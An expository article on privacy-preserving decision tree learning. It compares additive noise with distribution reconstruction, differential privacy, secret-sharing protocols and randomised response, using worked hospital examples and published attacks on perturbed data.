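# Privacy-preserving decision tree learning: randomisation, differential privacy and secure multiparty computation compared

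## Decision trees, and three ways to protect the data they learn from

Privacy-preserving decision tree learning grows decision trees from confidential records, such as patient files, while limiting what anyone learns about the people in them. A decision tree classifies a record by a series of tests. Each internal node tests one attribute, such as whether a patient smokes, and the record follows the branch that matches its value. The leaf at the end of the path holds the predicted class, such as sick or healthy. Chatel, Pyrgelis and colleagues (2021), in *SoK*, a survey of private tree learning, list medical diagnosis and fraud detection among the uses, and point out that people can read a tree and check how it reaches a prediction. Records in these fields are sensitive, and often no single institution has enough of them. A hospital may see only a handful of patients with a rare disease,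 but privacy law forbids it to pool their files with another hospital's unless it first anonymises or pseudonymises them.

Three frameworks address the problem. Randomisation changes each person's values at random, in a known way, before the data collector sees them. Differential privacy bounds how far a published result can depend on any one record. Secure multiparty computation uses cryptographic protocols to let several data holders compute a joint result without showing one another their inputs. All three rely on the fact that a tree-growing algorithm requires little information from the data.

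### How a tree grows

The classic algorithms work from the top down. *Induction of Decision Trees* (Quinlan, 1986) describes one of the best known, ID3. It starts with all the training records at the root and tries each attribute as a possible split, which is a test that divides the records at a node by their value for one attribute. It keeps the best split, sends each record down the matching branch, and repeats this at each new node. A node becomes a leaf when all its records belong to one class, or when no attributes remain to test, in which case it takes the majority class of its records. The method is greedy, meaning it never revises a split, so it can miss a better tree, as Quinlan acknowledged. Generating every tree that fits the data and picking the simplest would avoid this, but it is feasible only for small problems.

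Choosing the best split requires a measure of impurity, which is a number for how mixed the classes are in a set of records. The best split lowers it most. Two measures are standard. If a fraction p_c of the records belongs to class c, then, summing over the classes,

Entropy = −Σ p_c log₂ p_c

Gini index = 1 − Σ p_c²

Entropy and the Gini index are both zero when all the records share a class and largest when the classes are equally common (1 bit for entropy and 0.5 for the Gini index, with two classes). The Gini index is also the chance of mislabelling a record if one picks its label at random in proportion to the classes in the set. To score a split, the algorithm averages the impurity of the resulting groups, weighted by their size. ID3 uses entropy, and the drop from the entropy before the split to this average is the information gain. CART, another classic algorithm, uses the Gini index.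 Chatel and colleagues found that ID3 is the most common algorithm in research on private collaborative trees, even though the Gini index suits cryptography better because one can rewrite it with only additions and multiplications, whereas entropy needs a logarithm.

Take 1,000 patients, of whom 450 are sick, and two attributes, A and B, with two values each.

| Split | Group | Patients | Sick | Healthy | Gini index |
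|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | first value | 400 | 300 | 100 | 0.375 |
| A | second value | 600 | 150 | 450 | 0.375 |
| B | first value | 500 | 300 | 200 | 0.48 |
| B | second value | 500 | 150 | 350 | 0.42 |

Before any split the Gini index is 1 − 0.45² − 0.55² = 0.495. Splitting on A gives a weighted average of 0.4 × 0.375 + 0.6 × 0.375 = 0.375, and splitting on B gives 0.5 × 0.48 + 0.5 × 0.42 = 0.45. A gives the lower value, so it goes at the root. Entropy gives the same ranking, with an information gain of 0.181 bits for A and 0.067 for B. If the tree stopped growing there, it would label the first group sick and the second healthy, and would classify 750 of the 1,000 patients correctly. With B at the root it would classify 650 correctly.

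The calculation used eight counts and no individual patient records. Chaudhuri, Fayyad and Bernhardt, in *Scalable Classification over SQL Databases*, made the general point that an algorithm can score the splits at a node using only a table of how many records combine each attribute value with each class. Only building that table requires access to the data. The table typically stays the same size as records accumulate, so a million patients would still give eight counts here. Gehrke, Ramakrishnan and Ganti (1998), in *RainForest*, knew of no tree algorithm in the literature that departed from this pattern. Below the root, the algorithm needs fresh counts for the records that reach each node. After splitting on A, it must count how B and the classes combine among the 400 patients, and separately among the 600. A deep tree needs many such tables, built from smaller and smaller groups.

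Gehrke and colleagues also observed that nobody can rebuild the records from the root's counts. However, someone who already knows the records of 999 of the patients can subtract them from the counts and work out the thousandth.

### Three observers

Three kinds of observer might learn a patient's record. The data collector gathers the records and usually runs the algorithm. Other data holders have records of their own and take part in the training. The recipient of the tree sees only the finished model, and anyone can be a recipient if a hospital publishes it.

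Randomisation protects people's data from the data collector. In 2000 two pairs of researchers published papers titled *Privacy-Preserving Data Mining*, as *Privacy-preserving feature selection* (2020) notes. In one of them, Agrawal and Srikant showed how to learn a decision tree from values that people had disturbed before handing them over. The collector knows the distribution of the noise but not how much each person added, and from this it can estimate how the original values were distributed. This step, called distribution reconstruction, supplies the approximate counts for the tree. In the example, the collector could estimate that roughly 300 of the patients with A's first value are sick without knowing whether a given patient is one of them. Randomised response, an older method for yes-or-no questions, has each person give the true answer with a known probability and a false one otherwise.

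Differential privacy is meant to protect individual records from whoever receives the result. Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith introduced it in 2006 for statistics released from a confidential database, and a trained tree is a release of that kind. A tree can reveal individual records. ID3 keeps splitting until its leaves are pure, and Quinlan noted that in the worst case each leaf holds a single record. If that record is a patient's, anyone who knows the patient's attributes and knows that the patient was in the data can follow the path down and read the diagnosis. Capano, Böhler and Weggenmann (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of cryptography combined with differential privacy, stress that encrypting the data during training does not prevent such leaks. An attacker with access to the finished model may still work out, for instance, whether a particular record was in the training data.

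Secure multiparty computation protects each data holder's records from the other data holders. In the other paper of 2000, Lindell and Pinkas describe how two parties with records on different people can build an ID3 tree from their combined data. Their 2009 survey, *Secure Multiparty Computation for Privacy-Preserving Data Mining*, gives the standard motivating example of hospitals that want to mine their patient data jointly but are not allowed to pool it. Each party should learn only the result, as if a trusted outsider had collected the inputs, computed the result and returned it. Recent systems have the same aim, including *Guard-GBDT* (2025), a protocol for training boosted trees, which are many trees built in sequence, each correcting the last. The two parties hold different attributes of the same people, and the security proof assumes that they are semi-honest, meaning that they follow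 the protocol but try to learn from what they see.

### Differential privacy defined

Let M be a randomised procedure that takes a dataset and returns an output, such as a tree. Two datasets D and D′ are neighbouring if they differ in at most one record. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

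The probabilities come from M's random choices, with the data held fixed. Since the condition covers every pair, it also holds with D and D′ exchanged. Some definitions let neighbours differ by one record added or removed, others by one record changed, and the choice affects the noise. Adding a patient raises one of the four counts for attribute A by one, while changing a patient can lower one count and raise another. The sensitivity of a computed quantity is the most that one record can change it, and this determines how much noise the procedure needs.

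The parameter ε is the privacy budget, and smaller values mean stronger protection. One record can change the probability of any output by a factor of at most 1.105 at ε = 0.1, 2.72 at ε = 1, and 148 at ε = 5. Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal (2025), in *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning*, restate the definition as a limit on how well an observer who sees the output can guess whether a certain patient's record was in the data. The observer's rate of false alarms plus e^ε times the rate of misses must be at least 1 − δ, and the same holds with the two rates exchanged. With δ = 0 and equal rates, the observer errs at least 47.5% of the time at ε = 0.1, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The minimum error rate is 27% at ε = 1 and under 1% at ε = 5. These limits hold whatever else the observer knows, including the other 999 records.

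The term δ relaxes the guarantee and must be very small. A procedure that picks one of the 1,000 patients at random and prints the whole record satisfies the definition (for neighbours with one record changed) with ε = 0 and δ = 1/1,000, even though it always exposes one patient. Machine learning researchers therefore set δ far below one divided by the number of records.

Ordinary ID3 is not differentially private because it is deterministic. Suppose one patient's record decides whether ID3 ranks attribute A or B higher. ID3 then puts A at the root with probability 1 on one dataset and probability 0 on its neighbour, and no finite ε allows that difference. A private algorithm has to randomise, either by adding noise to the counts (the Laplace mechanism) or by choosing the split at random, with better splits more likely (the exponential mechanism). When an algorithm runs several queries on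 the same records, their ε values add up, so each further level of the tree uses more of the privacy budget. Later computation on the private output alone does not increase ε.

*A Comprehensive Guide to Differential Privacy* (2025) classifies the forms of differential privacy by who controls the raw data. In central differential privacy, a trusted party holds the true records and adds noise to what it publishes. In local differential privacy, each person's report already carries enough noise that, for any two values the person might hold, the probability of any given report differs by at most the factor e^ε. Nobody then has to trust the collector, but the counts are less accurate. Capano and colleagues give the error of a count over n people as constant in the central form and proportional to √n in the local form. For the 300 sick patients with A's first value, at ε = 1, the typical error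 is one or two patients in the central form and about thirty in the local form, if the whole budget goes on that one count. Even a large number of reports does not always make the local form accurate enough, and Capano and colleagues cite a Google telemetry system that collected billions of reports but missed a signal common to a million users.

### Secret shares and a two-party addition

Cryptographic protocols can hide counts without adding any error. Secret shares are random-looking pieces of a number that reveal nothing individually but give the number when all, or enough, of them are combined. In additive sharing, the pieces sum to the number in modular arithmetic, which wraps round past a fixed modulus as a clock does past twelve. For example, *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug–Target Interaction Prediction* (2026) splits 5, modulo 256, into 201 and 60, which sum to 261 and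 so wrap round to 5. One piece is drawn uniformly at random, which makes the other uniformly random too, whatever the secret, so either piece alone is consistent with every possible number.

Suppose two hospitals hold the records of different patients from among the 1,000. Of the 300 sick patients with A's first value, 180 are at the first hospital and 120 at the second. The hospitals agree on the modulus 1,024.

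- The first hospital splits 180 into 700 and 504, keeps 700 and sends 504 to the second.
- The second splits 120 into 753 and 391, keeps 753 and sends 391 to the first.
- The first adds the pieces it now holds: 700 + 391 = 1,091, which wraps to 67.
- The second does likewise: 504 + 753 = 1,257, which wraps to 233.

The hospitals now hold 67 and 233, which are shares of 300. Neither has learned the other's count, and once they had the shares, they did the addition without exchanging messages. Multiplication is harder. In *High Performance Logistic Regression for Privacy-Preserving Genome Analysis* (2020), two parties add shared numbers in this way but must exchange messages to multiply them.

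If the hospitals now reveal their shares to each other to get the total, the first hospital can subtract its own 180 from 300 and learn that the second hospital's number is 120, even though the protocol has worked correctly.

### Safe results and safe computation

Lindell and Pinkas (2009) illustrate the same difficulty with salaries. Two people can use a secure protocol to compute their average salary, and each can then work out the other's salary from the average and their own. Lindell and Pinkas therefore separate the problem of deciding which results are safe to compute and publish from the problem of computing a chosen result without pooling the data. Whether a hospital may publicise a decision tree learned from its patients' records is an example of the first problem. Secure multiparty computation solves only the second, and their survey mostly assumes that the result is either safe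 or essential. In their ID3 protocol, the parties reveal the winning attribute at each node, because the finished tree would show it anyway, and keep the underlying calculations hidden. The protocol does not guarantee that the tree itself will not expose a patient.

A data holder may also need to protect what it publishes without needing to protect the computation. A census bureau already holds everyone's answers, so it does not need cryptography to draw up its tables. It needs to know which tables it can publish without exposing a household, and Lindell and Pinkas see little use for secure protocols in that decision.

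Differential privacy deals with the question of safe results, and it replaces a yes-or-no judgement with a quantity, ε. A tree published at ε = 0.1 is safer than one published at ε = 5, but somebody still has to decide how much risk is acceptable. The central form also assumes a party that may hold all the records, which the two hospitals lack. Randomisation bears on both questions, because the collector and everyone downstream see only the disturbed records. How much those records reveal depends on the noise, and only the local form of differential privacy puts a firm bound on it.

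Lindell and Pinkas call the study of which results are safe to publish and the study of secure computation complementary, and Capano and colleagues treat combining them as a separate design problem. Combining them takes some care even for a single count. If one hospital generated the noise by itself, it could subtract that noise and its own count from the published total to find the other's count, so the hospitals have to generate the noise jointly without either seeing it.

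## Adding noise to each person's values: Agrawal and Srikant, 2000

Randomisation needs neither a trusted party nor a protocol between data holders, because each person randomises their own record before anyone collects it. Agrawal and Srikant considered two ways to disguise a number in *Privacy-Preserving Data Mining* (2000). A person can report only the interval it falls in, such as a salary between 50,000 and 60,000, or report the number with noise added, which they call value distortion. They set intervals aside because strong privacy needs wide ones, and a learner cannot distinguish values within the same interval.

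Under value distortion, a person whose true value is x reports w = x + r. The noise r comes from a uniform distribution between −α and α or from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. A browser plug-in could add the noise. Each person draws r once and reports the same w if asked again, because a collector could otherwise estimate x by averaging many answers.

The scheme covers only numeric attributes. For categorical attributes, Agrawal and Srikant suggested a form of randomised response. The scheme also adds no noise to the class label, so in the hospital example the collector would see every patient's diagnosis.

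### Estimating the original distribution

Suppose that attribute A in the example of 1,000 patients records whether a patient is over 50 and, for simplicity, that the 400 older patients are all 65 and the 600 younger ones all 35. Each patient adds Gaussian noise with σ = 15.3 years to their age, which puts about 16% of the reports on the wrong side of 50. A collector who takes the reports at face value will count, on average, 433 patients over 50, of whom 275 are sick, when the true figures are 400 and 300. The weighted Gini index for the split on A is then 0.442 instead of the true 0.375. Splitting on B gives 0.45, so the noise has removed almost all of A's advantage.

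Distribution reconstruction undoes most of this damage. Let w₁, …, wₙ be the reports and f_Y the known density of the noise. Bayes' rule turns each report into a set of probabilities over the values that could have produced it, and averaging these over all n people gives an estimate of the original density. Bayes' rule needs a prior distribution to start from, though, and the original distribution is exactly what the collector lacks. Agrawal and Srikant therefore begin with a flat distribution f⁰ and feed each estimate back in as the next prior:

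fʲ⁺¹(a) = (1/n) Σᵢ [ f_Y(wᵢ − a) · fʲ(a) / ∫ f_Y(wᵢ − z) · fʲ(z) dz ]

The first round assumes that half of the 450 sick patients are 65 and half are 35. A report of 58 is 7 years from 65 and 23 from 35, and the formula gives a probability of 0.74 that this patient is 65. Adding up these probabilities over all 450 reports gives an estimated share of older patients above one half, and the next round starts from that share. Once the estimated share reaches its true value of two thirds, the same report gives a probability of 0.85. The estimated number of older sick patients usually settles within about a dozen of 300. A separate run on the 550 healthy patients gives about 100 older patients, and from these counts the collector gets a Gini index near the true 0.375.

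Real ages take many values, so the procedure divides the range into intervals, treats every value as the midpoint of its interval, and estimates the share of people in each. Agrawal and Srikant aim for about 100 records per interval, with at least 10 intervals and at most 100, and they stop when successive estimates hardly differ. They had first tried adding noise to the current estimate and checking whether the result matched the reports, but this proved unreliable because quite different populations can look alike under heavy noise. This problem limits any method of reconstruction.

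Rakesh Agrawal and Srikant gave no proof that the loop converges. A year later, in *On the Design and Quantification of Privacy Preserving Data Mining Algorithms*, Dakshi Agrawal and Aggarwal replaced the midpoint shortcut with the exact probability that a value from a given interval, plus noise, produces the report. They proved that this corrected version converges to the maximum-likelihood estimate, the distribution under which the observed reports are most probable, and showed that the 2000 procedure approximates it. In one test they drew 500 values uniformly between 2 and 4 and added uniform noise between -1 and 1. They measured the mismatch between the true and estimated distributions on a scale from 0% (identical) to 100% (no overlap). The mismatch was 13.3% for the 2000 procedure and 4.9% for theirs. With Gaussian data and noise, it was 26.5% and 17.9%. The error shrinks towards zero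 as the number of records grows, so the method suits large populations.

### Growing the tree

The interval boundaries serve as candidate split points, and the reconstructed counts on either side of a boundary give its Gini index. Agrawal and Srikant tried three versions, which differ in when the reconstruction happens:

- Global reconstructs each attribute once, from all the records together.
- ByClass first separates the records by class and reconstructs each attribute within each class.
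- Local does the same as ByClass, but afresh at every node until few records remain.

Global does worst because it uses a single distribution for all classes combined. In the example, it would correctly estimate that 400 patients are over 50 and then treat the 400 highest reports as theirs. The noise would still distort the mix of sick and healthy patients in each group, which determines the impurity.

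After choosing a split, the algorithm still has to send each record down a branch without knowing its true value. It sorts the reports and assigns the lowest ones to the lowest interval until that interval reaches its estimated count, then fills the next interval in the same way. Under ByClass, the 300 sick patients with the highest reports go to the older branch. That is the right number of patients, but with the noise above, about 34 of them are really 35 years old, and the same number of 65-year-olds go to the younger branch. These errors don't affect the split on A, but they do affect the next split, because the algorithm then counts B among partly the wrong patients. Reconstructing one attribute at a time recovers the distribution of each but loses some of the information about how they occur together.

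A record with added noise would often follow the wrong path through the finished tree, so Agrawal and Srikant propose sending the tree to the user, whose own machine can apply it to the true values.

### Accuracy on synthetic records

They tested the method on 100,000 synthetic training records and 5,000 test records, with two equally common classes. Each record had nine attributes, including age (20 to 80), salary (20,000 to 150,000), education level and loan size. Five functions of increasing complexity defined the classes. They measured noise as a privacy level, the width of the interval that contains the true value with 95% confidence, as a percentage of the attribute's range. They tested levels from 10% to 200% and averaged accuracy over ten runs. They compared the results with those of a tree built from the undisturbed records and a tree built from the disturbed records without correction.

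At privacy levels of 25% and 50%, ByClass and Local came very close in accuracy to the tree built from undisturbed records. At 100%, they were within 5 percentage points of it for Functions 1, 4 and 5, and within 15 for Functions 2 and 3. Local was slightly more accurate than ByClass but took much more computation. Uniform noise reduced the accuracy of the uncorrected trees far more than Gaussian noise did, but the difference was small after correction.

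The easier functions have simple boundaries. Function 1 depends only on age, with cut points at 40 and 60. Functions 4 and 5 compare a weighted sum of income, loan and (in Function 5) home equity with a threshold, and about half the records lie on each side. Noise that moves records across such a boundary in both directions does little damage, and even the uncorrected trees did well there.

Functions 2 and 3 combine age with narrow bands of salary. In Function 2, people under 40 belong to the first class if they earn between 50,000 and 100,000, people from 40 to 59 if they earn between 75,000 and 125,000, and older people if they earn between 25,000 and 75,000. A tree must find five cut points on salary, 25,000 apart. At a privacy level of 100%, Gaussian noise on salary has a standard deviation of about 33,000, which is wider than the space between cut points, so a small error in the reconstruction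 shifts a cut point and misclassifies everyone between the true cut and the shifted one. Age doesn't help until the tree has split on salary, because before then both classes have the same age distribution. The tree trained on the original data also struggled with Function 2. It stopped growing at one node because no single split lowered the impurity, while the trees trained on noisy data found a false split there and then found the real one below it. The gap of up to 15 points for Function 2 is therefore measured against a weak baseline.

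The benchmark also favours the method because it supplies 100,000 records and spreads age and salary evenly over their ranges. The method did much worse in a later test on real data. Liu, Kantarcioglu and Thuraisingham, in *Privacy Preserving Decision Tree Mining from Perturbed Data* (2009), used six numeric attributes in US census records to predict whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars a year. They trained on 10,000 records and tested on 16,281, using C4.5, Quinlan's successor to ID3. Without noise, the tree was right 83.4% of the time. The table gives the accuracy on undisturbed test records after training on disturbed ones. The signal-to-noise ratio is the variance of the data divided by the variance of the noise.

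| Noise in training data | Tree after reconstruction | Tree with no correction | Modified C4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, ratio 1.7 | 24.5% | 79.6% | 80.7% |
| Gaussian, ratio 1.3 | 25.2% | 79.0% | 79.7% |
| Gaussian, ratio 1.0 | 69.3% | 77.7% | 76.6% |
| Gaussian, ratio 0.5 | 36.0% | 77.3% | 77.0% |
| Uniform | 78.7% | 80.3% | 80.3% |

The modified C4.5 in the last column skips reconstruction. For each report and each candidate split, it computes the probability that the true value lies below the split point. If this probability exceeds a threshold, it sends the record down the branch for lower values. A threshold of 0.3 worked best for Gaussian noise and 0.5 for uniform noise.

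Reconstruction did worse than leaving the noise in. The trees it produced scored 86% to 94% on test data reconstructed in the same way, which suggests that they had learned its artefacts. The scores in the other two columns are less impressive than they look, because roughly 76% of the people in this data set earn 50,000 or less, and a rule that predicts this for everyone would score about 76%. A score of 24% is about what a tree would get by classifying nearly everyone as a high earner. Reconstruction may have failed partly because real attributes such as capital gains are zero for most people, and a sharp spike is hard to recover from noisy values. Liu, Kantarcioglu and Thuraisingham attribute the failure to the general difficulty of estimating a distribution from finite data. The good results of 2000 therefore do not carry over reliably to other data at these noise levels.

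### How much privacy the noise gives

The interval used to define the privacy levels can be calculated at any degree of confidence. At 95%, it is 3.92σ wide for Gaussian noise and 0.95 × 2α wide for uniform noise. Ages span 60 years, so a privacy level of 100% needs σ = 60/3.92 ≈ 15.3 years or α = 60/1.9 ≈ 31.6 years. The last two rows of the table, which are not from the 2000 paper, apply the signal-to-noise ratio (for ages spread evenly from 20 to 80) and the later definition of local differential privacy to the same noise.

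| Age at a privacy level of 100% | Gaussian noise | Uniform noise |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the noise | σ ≈ 15.3 | α ≈ 31.6 |
| Interval width at 95% confidence | 60 years | 60 years |
| Interval width at 99.9% confidence | 104 years | 63 years |
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 1.28 | 0.90 |
| Local differential privacy | ε ≈ 24 at δ = 10⁻⁵ | δ at least 0.95, whatever the ε |

The interval width depends only on the noise, not on what the observer already knows. Anyone who knows that ages run from 20 to 80 can place a person in a 60-year interval without seeing a report, yet at a level of 200% the measure gives an interval of 120 years. A report can only narrow the possibilities further. With uniform noise at a level of 100%, for example, a report of −10 can come only from someone under 22. If ages are also spread evenly, a report leaves an interval of 41 years on average, and about 26 people in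 100,000 give reports so extreme that they reveal the person's age to within a year.

Agrawal and Aggarwal made the same objection with a smaller example. Half the values lie between 0 and 1, the other half lie between 4 and 5, and the noise is uniform between −1 and 1. The interval measure gives a privacy of 2 at 100% confidence. But the collector reconstructs the distribution, which is the purpose of the method, and so learns of the two clusters. Any report between −1 and 2 must come from the lower cluster and any report between 3 and 6 from the upper one, which narrows the original value to an interval of length at most 1. A more accurate reconstruction therefore gives an observer more help in guessing individual values.

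They proposed a measure based on entropy that takes this knowledge into account. The privacy of a value is 2^h, where h is its differential entropy in bits (the version of entropy for continuous quantities). This equals the width of the uniform distribution that would leave the observer equally uncertain. In the two-cluster example, privacy falls from 2 before the report to 0.84 after it, a loss of 58%. For evenly spread ages with uniform noise at the 100% level, it falls from 60 years to about 37. Agrawal and Srikant preferred Gaussian noise for privacy because of its wide intervals at high confidence, but by the entropy measure uniform noise works better when the data are also uniform.

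Entropy is an average over everyone, so it can be high even when a few people are badly exposed. Evfimievski, Gehrke and Srikant (2003) pointed out that an observer may become highly confident that some of the randomised records have a certain property even though privacy holds on average. This is the case for the 26 people with extreme reports.

Differential privacy is a worst-case standard, and uniform noise does not meet it. A 20-year-old's report lies between −11.6 and 51.6, and an 80-year-old's lies between 48.4 and 111.6. A report of 60 is possible for the second person and impossible for the first, so no finite ε can bound the ratio of the two probabilities. Relaxing the definition with δ does not help. About 95% of a 20-year-old's reports fall below 48.4, where an 80-year-old's never do, so δ would have to be at least about 0.95.

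Gaussian noise can produce any report from any age, but the ratio of the probabilities grows without limit for extreme reports, so it too needs a δ above zero. For two values a distance Δ apart, the smallest δ that works with a given ε is

δ = Φ(Δ/2σ − εσ/Δ) − e^ε · Φ(−Δ/2σ − εσ/Δ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. With Δ = 60, σ = 15.3 and δ = 10⁻⁵, this gives ε ≈ 23.7. The corresponding factor e^ε is about 20 billion, which amounts to no guarantee at all. To reach ε = 1 at the same δ, σ would have to be about 224 years. These figures cover one attribute, and the privacy loss grows with each further attribute that a person reports.

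The noise hides small differences between people reasonably well but large ones badly. Privacy is weakest when an observer is trying to tell a 20-year-old from an 80-year-old. Checking whether the reported age exceeds 50 gives the wrong answer only 2.5% of the time. For a 40-year-old and a 45-year-old, the best cutoff is wrong about 43% of the time, which is close to guessing.

### Filtering the noise out

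So far the observer has looked at one attribute at a time, but a medical record has many, and they tend to be related. Du gives an extreme case in *When Does Randomization Fail to Protect Privacy?* If every attribute in a record holds the same number and each gets its own noise, the observer can average the noisy copies. With eight copies and σ = 15.3 years, averaging reduces the standard deviation of the error to 5.4 years and the 95% interval from 60 years to 21. Drawing the noise only once per value was supposed to prevent averaging, but correlated attributes make it possible again.

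Kargupta, Datta and colleagues, in *On the Privacy Preserving Properties of Random Data Perturbation Techniques* (2003), turned this weakness into a method of record recovery. It relies on the covariance matrix, which records how each pair of attributes varies together, and on the matrix's eigenvalues, each of which measures how much the records vary along one direction in the space of attributes. Independent noise varies about equally in every direction. Correlated data vary mostly along a few. The attack has four steps:

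1. Compute the covariance matrix of the disturbed records and its eigenvalues.
2. Work out the range of eigenvalues that noise alone would produce. For n attributes and many more records, m, random matrix theory puts them between σ²(1 − √(n/m))² and σ²(1 + √(n/m))².
3. Discard every direction whose eigenvalue falls within that range.
4. Project the disturbed records onto the remaining directions. The result estimates the original records.

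The attackers' main synthetic data set had 35 attributes and 300 records, for which the noise eigenvalues should lie between about 0.43σ² and 1.80σ². Each attribute followed a regular pattern across the records, such as a sine, square or triangular wave. At a signal-to-noise ratio of about 1.5, the filter separated the data from the noise cleanly and closely estimated the individual values. The attackers also recovered a piece of recorded music at a ratio of 1.3, after splitting its single column of sound samples into several to form a matrix. The attack worked reasonably well down to a ratio of about 1 and failed below that. It did poorly even at 1.1 on radar measurements of the ionosphere, which are themselves very random.

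Such a filter suits smooth waves and music, because their regularity concentrates the variation in a few directions. Kargupta and colleagues also report success on a column of values that they describe as independent. That is puzzling, because the filter relies on correlation and independent values have none. The result probably depends on how they ordered the values. For patients' records, the attack should succeed only to the extent that the attributes are correlated.

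Huang, Du and Chen (2005), in *Deriving private information from randomized data*, confirmed that correlation is the key factor, both in theory and in experiments with two attacks of their own. Their first attack gets the covariance of the original data by subtracting the noise variance σ² from the diagonal of the disturbed data's covariance matrix, then keeps only the k strongest directions. Liu, Giannella and Kargupta, in *A Survey of Attack Techniques on Privacy-Preserving Data Perturbation Methods*, give the mean squared error left by the noise as σ²k/n, where n is the number of attributes. With eight identical attributes, k = 1 and n = 8, so the error is σ²/8, the same as from averaging. In Du's illustration, dropping half the directions when attributes are strongly correlated removes half the noise but might lose less than 10% of the information in the data. The second attack finds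 the most probable original record, given the report and the distribution of the data. This helps the attacker even with a single attribute. If ages followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 17.3 years, the attacker's typical error would fall from 15.3 years to about 11.5.

Keeping the noise distribution secret offers little protection. Datta, Kargupta and Sivakumar, in *Homeland Defense, Privacy-Sensitive Data Mining, and Random Value Distortion*, estimated the noise variance from the disturbed data by fitting the theoretical noise curve to the smaller eigenvalues. In one example they estimated 0.664 when the true variance was 0.68, and the error stayed within 10% in all their experiments. Secrecy would also defeat the method's purpose, since the collector needs to know the noise distribution for the reconstruction.

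At the 100% privacy level, Gaussian noise on age gives a signal-to-noise ratio of 1.28, within the range where the filter works. For any evenly spread attribute, the ratio falls to 1 only at a privacy level of about 113%. The good accuracy figures of 2000 were therefore obtained with noise that an attacker could largely remove from strongly correlated records. The synthetic benchmark did not reveal the problem because its attributes are mostly independent. Adding more noise would stop the filter, but Dutta, Kargupta and colleagues observed in *Analysis Of Privacy Preserving Random Perturbation Techniques* that a mining algorithm would then also have trouble finding accurate patterns. They extended the attack to yes-or-no data such as shopping baskets and links in a network.

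### Matching the noise to the data

Huang and colleagues proposed giving the noise the same correlations as the data. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the original records, the noise has covariance βΣ for some positive β, and the disturbed records have covariance (1 + β)Σ. This preserves the correlations between attributes, which helps the miner. The noise also lies along the same directions as the data, so a filter that discards the weak directions removes little of it. In their experiments, both attacks became less accurate as the correlations of the noise approached those of the data.

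This remedy undercuts the original appeal of randomisation, because someone has to know Σ before anyone adds noise. In the setting of 2000 nobody does, since each person adds noise to their record on their own and the collector never sees the originals. The remedy suits an organisation that already holds true records and wants to release a disguised copy, such as a hospital with its own files. The collector could perhaps estimate Σ from an earlier survey and send it to everyone, but the new population might not resemble the old one.

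Correlated noise also does not remove the privacy risk of reconstruction itself. The survey by Liu, Giannella and Kargupta cites work by Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, who reconstructed several attributes jointly and found that the result could still disclose individuals, more so as the number of attributes grew. A joint distribution over many attributes has regions with very few people, where an unusual patient stands out. Kargupta and colleagues suggested multiplying the data by a random matrix instead of adding noise, but the survey also describes attacks on that approach.

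A data holder who stays with independent noise can at least calculate the risk. *Determining Error Bounds for Spectral Filtering Based Reconstruction Methods* (2008) derives upper and lower limits on the error of the filtering attack. An attacker can use the upper limit to judge how far to trust the recovered values, and the data holder can use the lower one to choose the amount of noise. These limits apply only to that attack, and a better one could have a smaller error. Evfimievski and colleagues took a more general approach, called amplification, which limits how much any report can reveal about a person. The limit requires no assumption about the distribution of the original data, so it holds even if the collector reconstructs that distribution.

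## Randomised response: Du and Zhan, 2003, and the link to local differential privacy

Additive noise suits ages and salaries, but many entries in a medical record are yes-or-no answers. Warner's *Randomized Response* (1965) describes a way to disguise such answers in surveys that estimate how many people belong to a group they would rather not admit to. Call this group A and everyone else B. Out of the interviewer's sight, the respondent spins a spinner that points to A with probability p and to B otherwise, then says only whether it points to their own group. The interviewer cannot tell whether a "yes" comes from a member of A whose spinner landed on A or a member of B whose spinner landed on B. Warner pointed out that the statistics are the same if the respondent makes a statement that is true with probability p and false otherwise, which is the form later work uses.

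If a share π of the population belongs to A, the expected share of "yes" answers is πp + (1 − π)(1 − p). Setting this equal to the observed share λ and solving gives the estimate

π̂ = (λ − (1 − p)) / (2p − 1)

The estimate is right on average but less precise than a direct count. With n respondents its variance is

π(1 − π)/n + p(1 − p)/((2p − 1)²n)

The first term is the usual sampling error, and the second comes from the spinner. If half the population belongs to A and p = 0.75, the survey needs about 400 people to reach a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. A direct question would need about 100 if everyone answered truthfully.

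Warner proposed the method because people often don't answer truthfully when asked directly. In one of his calculations, 60% of the population belongs to A, the sample has 1,000 people, and one member of A in ten denies it when asked directly. The randomised survey then has 40% of the direct survey's mean squared error at p = 0.7, but 162% at p = 0.6. Warner assumed that everyone follows the spinner honestly, and he left it to experiments to test whether they would.

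### One random choice for the whole record

Building a decision tree requires data on how attributes and classes occur together, so disguising one answer is not enough. In *Using Randomized Response Techniques for Privacy-Preserving Data Mining*, Du and Zhan (2003) argued that randomising each attribute separately sharply reduces data quality as the number of attributes grows. In their scheme, each person makes one random choice for the whole record, sending it truthfully with probability θ and otherwise sending its complement, with every value reversed. Someone whose true record is 110 sends either 110 or 001.

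Let E be a condition on the record, such as "A has its first value and the patient is sick", and let Ē be the same condition with every value reversed. Write P for a share of the true records and P* for a share of the reports. A report satisfies E if the true record satisfies E and the person told the truth, or if the true record satisfies Ē and the person lied. The same reasoning applies to Ē, so

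P*(E) = θ·P(E) + (1 − θ)·P(Ē)

P*(Ē) = θ·P(Ē) + (1 − θ)·P(E)

Multiplying the upper equation by θ and the lower one by 1 − θ, then subtracting, removes P(Ē) and leaves

P(E) = [θ·P*(E) − (1 − θ)·P*(Ē)] / (2θ − 1)

The formula works for any θ except one half, where truth and lies are equally likely, so the reports carry no information about which of the two records is true.

In the hospital example, 1 stands for A's first value and for "sick". The true share of (A=1, sick) is 0.30 and that of its mirror image, (A=0, healthy), is 0.45. At θ = 0.7 the collector should see 0.30 × 0.7 + 0.45 × 0.3 = 0.345 of the reports in the first category and 0.45 × 0.7 + 0.30 × 0.3 = 0.405 in the second. The formula recovers the true share of (A=1, sick) as (0.7 × 0.345 − 0.3 × 0.405)/0.4 = 0.30. The same calculation on the other pair, with expected shares of 0.115 and 0.135, recovers 0.10 for (A=1, healthy)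 and 0.15 for (A=0, sick).

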